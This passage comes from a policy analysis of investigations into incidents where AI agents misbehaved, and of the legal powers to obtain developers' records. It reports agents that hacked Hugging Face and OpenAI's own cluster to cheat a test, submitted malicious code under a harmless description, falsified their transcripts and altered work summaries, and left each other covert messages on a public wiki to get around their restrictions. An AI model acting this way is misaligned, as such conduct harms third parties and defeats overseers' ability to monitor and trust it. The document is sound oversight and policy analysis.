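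The investigators also could not use the sample to find messages that agents had sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same software. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. The test also compared messages and transcripts that both came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's own logs would have provided a more independent comparison.

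### Using one of the models involved to analyse the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the three investigators could not read them all. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

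Some of the agents' work was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the case. It suggested that the first reviewer might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

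Cotra said the researchers did not believe Sol had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

The investigators anticipated this objection and said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is clearly true, but it does not explain their choice of model. Commenters on an online forum asked whether they could have used another company's model. Sending the transcripts to a competitor would have raised confidentiality problems. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own machines and shared less of its training with the agents under investigation, though it might have been less capable.

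The reliance on Sol weakens some findings more than others. The investigators could check a count of messages or trace a quotation to its source, but they were much less able to catch an error in a conclusion that something was rare. For instance, they reported that agents seldom reasoned about deceiving humans, as opposed to automated checks. This finding, one of the more reassuring, depends on searches by a model that tended to be charitable to the agents. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they were not independent either.

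### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI used its right to redact the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some of the context about how it had trained and used the main model. Between 1 and 24 August, it commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

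The agreement let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. They also stated at the front that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is a useful safeguard that other investigators could easily copy. It tells readers that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, but nobody outside can judge how much the missing context about training matters.

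Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. They said this concern had affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about keeping an airline's goodwill, because the law requires it to investigate crashes whether or not the airline invites it.

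### The critics

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Citing the New York Times, he said that the company had dictated the terms of the inquiry and allowed data on only one week. He asked why it had limited the period, whether it had refused the investigators anything, and whether they had seen the complete logs of the agents' instructions. He also asked when OpenAI's own safety committee had learned of the incident, and set a deadline of 24 September. He argued for mandatory independent audits, which one of his bills would require.

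The senator was right about the period in practice, although formally it covered 18 days. He was less accurate in saying that the agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. According to the investigators, agents that gave up their own tasks did so to gather information about the scorer.

Blumenthal also pointed out that OpenAI had said its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than earlier ones, and that safety researchers had warned that technical changes to its chain of thought could make investigations like this one harder. Wijk and colleagues learned why the agents joined the attack mostly by reading the agents' reasoning. If a future model does less of its reasoning in readable text, investigators will learn less from its transcripts, even with full access.

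On the forum, one commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite METR again. Another thought the investigators should have pressed for the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if the company refused. Withdrawal is the strongest threat available to an investigator without legal powers, but withdrawing in August would have left the public with OpenAI's account and no outside report. The investigators made a milder threat by insisting on describing the gaps in their data, which led OpenAI to supply four times as many transcripts.

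Wijk and colleagues called the inquiry an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI for its help. They said OpenAI's staff had answered questions openly during an unusually busy period. OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to incidents in training and testing. Altman later said he supported giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

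### Would the inquiry count as effective?

Measured against the Strasbourg court's criteria for investigating deaths, the inquiry had mixed results.

| Criterion | How the inquiry did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities act on their own initiative | OpenAI invited the investigators, and no public body appointed them | No |
| Independence | Outsiders did the work without a fee, but OpenAI controlled the records, scope and redactions | Partly |
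| Adequacy | It reconstructed most of the attack but not its origins in training or the company's decisions | Partly |
| Promptness | It began ten days after OpenAI noticed the activity and reported four weeks later | Yes |
| Public scrutiny | It published detailed findings and described its limits, but outsiders cannot check the transcripts | Mostly |
| Involvement of those harmed | The published terms gave Hugging Face no role | No |

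Independence is the hardest of these to judge, because under the Tunç judgment it depends on how much OpenAI's control harmed the investigation. The investigators do not seem to have favoured OpenAI on the questions they could ask. They reported, for example, that no agent in their transcripts had tried to alert a human to what was happening. But OpenAI's control harmed the investigation by ruling out other questions, most of which concerned the company's own conduct.

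The inquiry was only partly adequate for the same reason. It could name individual agents and identify which of them led the attack, but it could not establish which people had let the tests continue after the warnings in June and July.

Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion and knew which of the agents' actions had done real harm, so it could have contributed more than a complaint. A party system like the NTSB's would have let the company's engineers help establish the facts while the investigators kept control of the report.

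### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic began searching its own test records after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four break-ins by Claude models that the company had found.

The agreement was to run for eight weeks, and the two sides could agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's staff had permission to share confidential information. Anthropic published the full transcript of the most serious incident so that others could build on its analysis.

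These terms improve on OpenAI's. With transcripts from other periods, METR could look for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Staff who can speak freely might explain decisions that the transcripts don't show. People could also read much more of the evidence themselves, because the four incidents involved only seven runs by agents working alone. But Anthropic could end the inquiry after eight weeks by declining to extend it, and it did not say when it announced the agreement whether it could redact or block the findings.

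For an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and they said they had not changed any of their conclusions during the company's review. They expected different terms in future.

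METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out that METR's 5 November report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, was a separate project. That project gives some idea of what deeper access can achieve. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic supplied sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR could hardly have shown this from public information.

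Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason implies that publication itself could endanger the public. That may be true, but Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy, and no judge or public body reviewed its decision.

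## How has evidence come out when a developer did not hand it over?

Outsiders have learned about incidents from victims' logs, traces on public websites, regulators who compared what a company had told them, and lawsuits. These sources depend less on the developer's goodwill than an inquiry held at the developer's invitation, but they mostly cover the part of an incident that reached someone outside the developer.

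### The victim's logs

Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure and that the company had logged more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

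Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. The summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Some of the evidence came from a third party's test environment that the attackers had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and could then match the attackers' commands with what happened on its own platform.

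OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, was much less specific about the attack but answered questions that Hugging Face could not.

| Question | Hugging Face, 16 and 27 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| When did the attack happen? | 9 to 13 July, timed to the minute | No dates |
| How many actions? | About 17,600 | No figure |
| Which models? | Unknown on 16 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model, among others |
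| How did they get online? | Relied on OpenAI's explanation | Through an unknown flaw in a software package service |
| What did they reach? | Five customer datasets, internal data and credentials | Test solutions in a production database |

OpenAI (2026) said in that disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but it left out that OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

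Hugging Face inferred correctly that the attackers wanted to cheat on a test. But its timeline refers to a single "agent", and the transcripts later showed that about 700 agents had taken part. Its reassuring findings also depend on how complete its logs were. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing left the system.

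Other victims may have no useful logs. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a contractor that tests models for AI developers, describes how several models attacked a real company whose web address matched a fictional name in one of Irregular's exercises. The company's site lacked several common security measures. Irregular said this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, which made it hard even for the testers to detect. A small company with weak security might never have noticed the attack.

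### Posts on a German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers searched the open internet for other AI agents: Sydney Von Arx (who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale), Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that they asked an AI model how agents with restricted access might still be able to write to websites, and to what kinds. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the search led them to DSEwiki, a site for German programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

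The agents had been doing timed web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. A moderator noticed the strange posts in June and began deleting them, but the researchers rebuilt the pages from the wiki's edit history. They counted about 17,000 posts on the wiki and about 18,000 across all the sites they found, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Senator Blumenthal, in a letter to OpenAI, put the number on the German site at nearly 20,000.

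The researchers then had to work out whose agents these were. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name. Some 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The timing was stronger evidence. On 21 June someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a short burst in early July. This suggested that the agents were OpenAI's and that its staff had found them. The researchers published on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later.

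OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published nine days before the researchers' report, said that agents in training sometimes left one another messages in outside systems, and illustrated this with a hypothetical example. The researchers pointed to a real website, with dates and thousands of messages. They also showed that agents had evaded OpenAI's controls during web research, not only in cybersecurity tests. Nearly all of the activity came before the period that OpenAI let the METR and Redwood researchers study.

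OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning that models had not followed human intentions, and that it had historically treated misalignment as a research matter. That approach is reasonable when a model misbehaves in a laboratory, but much less convincing when agents have spent weeks writing to someone else's website and a volunteer has had to clean up after them.

Anyone can check public traces, which is a great advantage over transcripts that only invited researchers may read. But the wiki contains only what the agents posted, not their instructions or full reasoning, so it cannot show why they picked that site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training, which only OpenAI could confirm.

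Attribution is harder without such clues. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

### What Cruise told its regulators

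On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met state and federal regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by the company. The staff at the meetings planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, but connection problems interfered with the playback, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

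The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits 11 days later.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine in return for a deferred prosecution. Quinn Emanuel's review had blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and found no plan to deceive. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the review. The prosecutors' case concerned a written report, and a bad internet connection could not explain what the report left out.

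The fines were tiny for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, but the suspension stopped its driverless service in California. Regulators could act quickly because Cruise needed their permission to operate. An AI developer that needs no licence to run a model risks less by giving an incomplete account.

Comparing accounts exposes missing evidence only if a company has told two agencies different things, or if one of them has a better source. If Cruise had given every agency the same shortened video, officials might not have found a discrepancy. They also learned from the comparison only that something was missing, and the department still had to get the footage from Cruise.

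Something similar could happen with AI incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. If European officials could share such reports with their American counterparts, a company would find it harder to tell one government less than another.

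### The computer from a crashed Tesla

In Benavides v. Tesla, the lawsuit over the 2019 Florida crash, the plaintiffs recovered the missing collision snapshot from the car's Autopilot computer, which the police had kept as evidence. The car had deleted its copy after uploading the file to Tesla, but deleted data usually stays in memory until something overwrites it. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to rely on Tesla's account of what its servers held.

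The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead and failed to respond properly. In August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The rest was Tesla's one-third share of the victims' losses. The jury held the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, responsible for the other two-thirds. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial.

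A court can also order a company to hand over records that no device contains. The American law firm Steptoe warns that messages between AI agents could have legal consequences, because the federal rule on producing documents in civil cases covers electronic data. Someone harmed by an agent could therefore ask for its messages as well as its developer's emails.

That person would first need a claim worth bringing. Naibel Benavides's family and her injured boyfriend waited more than six years for a verdict, and many similar cases settle before any evidence becomes public. Some victims also have good reasons not to sue. Hugging Face, for example, worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined its programme for giving security teams access to advanced models. The verdict is also limited as evidence, because it settled how a jury divided the blame for one crash, but not how often Autopilot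 made the same mistake or which design decisions had caused it.

### When nothing leaves the developer's systems

From 13 to 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke further into OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face's logs could not have recorded this, and nobody outside OpenAI had an injury to sue over. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the break-in in August. If it had not, outsiders would probably not have found out unless an employee told them.

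Some failures leave even less evidence. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misalignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, models in two of the cases had altered summaries of their own work, in one to cover up mistakes and in the other to disregard their normal constraints. Searching the public internet would not have uncovered either case.

Staff can reveal that an incident happened and what managers knew about it. In the wiki case, the site's logs suggested that OpenAI had discovered its agents in June, but could not show what happened inside the company afterwards. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet, in a story NDTV ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people said that investigators who wanted a wider inquiry had met resistance from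 colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

The public cannot settle that dispute, because the sources are anonymous and the relevant messages belong to OpenAI. An unnamed employee may also have seen only part of what happened, or have a grievance. Such accounts are most useful to investigators deciding which records to demand. In his letter, for example, Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", and he asked the company to list them all.

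OpenAI now has an internal channel for reporting unexpected model behaviour. Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to do so. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12. The company set no timetable for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones.

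OpenAI said its first six reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about. It had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the public software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. An employee who thinks the company has wrongly kept a case private can still go to a regulator or a journalist, but the personal risk depends partly on whether a whistleblower statute covers the disclosure.

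## What can the law already compel an AI developer to hand over?

An employee who goes to a regulator can describe a record, but the regulator needs legal power to obtain it. Several American and European authorities can now demand records from AI developers. Nearly all are government bodies or courts. Outside researchers, such as those OpenAI let in in July 2026, cannot use these powers themselves.

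| Who can demand records | What they can demand | Legal basis | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information about general-purpose AI models, and access to the models | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| National authorities in the EU | Documentation, data and sometimes source code for high-risk AI systems | EU AI Act, Article 74 | Fines under national law |
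| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and testimony | FTC Act, section 20 | Court order, then contempt |
| Committees of the US Congress | Documents and testimony | Congress's constitutional power to investigate | Contempt, with up to a year in prison |
| Courts hearing a lawsuit | Records relevant to the claim | Rules of civil procedure and, in the EU, the Product Liability Directive | Penalties within the case, such as losing a disputed point |

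California and New York also have AI safety laws, but these mainly require developers to submit reports. They do not expressly let the office that receives a report demand the logs it is based on.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law, known as SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

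1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
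3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

New York legislators copied this definition from California's law when they amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026.

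| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
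| Public records requests | Reports are exempt | Reports are exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | For some safety staff | None |

The reports can contain very little. California's form has to ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Officials may pass a report to legislators, but they may first remove what the company calls trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get at most a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

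Neither law requires a developer to keep its transcripts after an incident. The closest requirement is that a company that publishes a safety document with redactions must keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore report an incident on the fourteenth day, delete the logs on the thirtieth and still comply with SB 53. New York may be able to close this gap, because *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the new office to consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

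Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against a company that, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but face no fine under either law if they do not.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not cover disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected the people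 who told Reuters about the German wiki.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments to New York's original Act removed its protections for employees and contractors and its requirement for an annual independent audit. Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California

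The Hugging Face attack was the first prominent test of SB 53. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category, deception, is harder to rule out. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym measured whether agents could exploit software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Later in August, the METR and Redwood researchers reported that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A lawyer could still argue that this did not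 demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But Snow gave his view before that evidence was public, and his office had no power under SB 53 to ask for the transcripts.

The Office of Emergency Services responded to criticism by saying that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since a flood of minor reports would help nobody, but a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion means that California will mostly learn officially about disasters and not about the near misses that might have warned of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) accepts the law's basic approach but argues that California must make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

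California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. California's general law on state investigations lets him subpoena documents and witnesses, so he does not need SB 53 to investigate.

### What Europe can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or recruitment.

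Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and asks for a first report of these within five days.

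Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate the incident, and until they have told the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This restriction is the closest any of these AI laws comes to the American rule against moving aircraft wreckage.

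Article 74 lets national authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other tests have proved insufficient. Investigating the cause of an incident is not in itself a ground for access to source code under the Act.

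Most of this will not apply for some time, because amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, an agent that reorders a hospital's medicines might not count as high-risk, depending on what else it does.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, through an API or the source code, if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. One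 group of requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and their summaries of training data.

The EU AI Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that it did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office called its first letters "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for certain other AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 101, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, has no such exception, so a developer that ignored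 one of these letters would be taking a considerable risk.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in this case.

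The Commission's position is easier to defend for the small share of agents that ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol than for the great majority, which used an unreleased model. For those, the Commission would have to rely on a broader argument. It could argue that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although that phrase seems to refer to planned trials and not to an escape. If a court sided with the companies, the Commission could lose access to the records of the models most likely to surprise their developers.

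OpenAI seems to have told the European Commission promptly. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public two days after it noticed the suspicious activity, so its briefing probably came within the code's five days. But the briefing may not have been the written report that the code asks for, and the public has seen neither a briefing nor a report.

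Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and anyone who helps them must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Officials can publish conclusions, but someone who wants to check those conclusions has no right under the Act to see the transcripts.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October 2026. The FTC confirmed that it was looking for possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reports that it asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. About two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, but did not confirm whether it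 had demanded testimony from OpenAI executives, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*.

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. This power is much more flexible than SB 53 because it does not require a specific AI law or a minimum number of casualties. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, as the NTSB does with its subpoenas.

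The agency must connect its questions to a possible violation. It could investigate whether OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards, and would probably need the company's messages about earlier warnings to do so. It would have more trouble justifying an open-ended study of how training led agents to cooperate. The law also restricts what the agency can publish from the evidence it receives, so most of that evidence may stay secret if the case ends in a settlement.

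Section 6(b) of the FTC Act might suit an inquiry into causes better. It lets the FTC order companies to supply information for a general study without suspecting any of them of an offence. In January 2024 the FTC used it to order five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to describe their investments and partnerships within 45 days. The agency could use the same power to compare incidents across developers and publish its findings, leaving out trade secrets.

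The FTC's independence is also in some doubt. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force on AI that seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The same government is promoting the industry and deciding how hard to press it for records, though this does not show that Ferguson has favoured either company.

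### Can a confidentiality agreement block Congress?

By September 2026, members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success, Mission Local reported. They had sent letters, which a company can answer selectively. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas, but committees can, and the majority party controls the committees. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats plan to examine, and cites Senator Ed Markey's prediction that they would issue a large number of subpoenas.

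A private confidentiality agreement does not normally block a congressional subpoena, because two parties cannot limit Congress's power to obtain evidence by contract. Many such agreements allow disclosures required by law, often with a duty to warn the other party first. The warning gives a company time to negotiate with the committee, but no power to block the disclosure.

A congressional committee could subpoena the outside researchers as well as OpenAI. The researchers may still have their private report, which quoted more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI let them publish. A subpoena would also protect them, because handing over the report in response to a letter might breach their agreement with OpenAI. However, developers might give later investigators less if they expected Congress to collect it.

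The Supreme Court requires a congressional subpoena to serve a valid legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to pass a law, so a committee cannot use one simply to punish a company. Witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves. If a company defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, which may take months or years. Committees can publish what they obtain, including material a company considers secret, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in official proceedings.

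### Criminal investigators and courts

According to Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. Criminal investigators have stronger powers than any AI regulator because they can get a warrant and copy a company's records before the company selects what to hand over. But the main American law against hacking applies to people who intentionally gain access without permission, so prosecutors may have no case if no one at OpenAI intended the attack. The records they gather for a grand jury also normally stay secret.

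In a civil lawsuit, either side can demand relevant documents from the other, and from third parties by subpoena. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, so they may be able to obtain internal records this way. Courts often let companies limit who sees sensitive documents, so the public may learn what happened long after the lawyers do, or never.

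A company has to preserve its records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deletes electronic records after that, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion after 30 days, before anyone has complained, usually carries no penalty. Someone harmed by an AI agent should therefore send the developer a written request to preserve the transcripts straight away, even before deciding whether to sue.

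The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who can show that their claim is plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

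This presumption works much like the adverse inferences that international courts draw against states. In the invented hospital case, if the Directive applied and the supplier refused to produce the agent's transcript, the presumption would help the patients' families. But a supplier with something worse to hide might prefer to lose the case. The families would then get compensation, but neither they nor other hospitals would learn why the agent cancelled the order.

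Hugging Face could not have used the Directive, which compensates people and not companies. It also excludes damage to property used only for business.

### Ways in for outside investigators

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so outside researchers, such as those at METR, could in principle examine a model even if its developer objected. The Commission would choose the experts and set their task, and they would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission's scientific panel can also ask it to request information from a developer.

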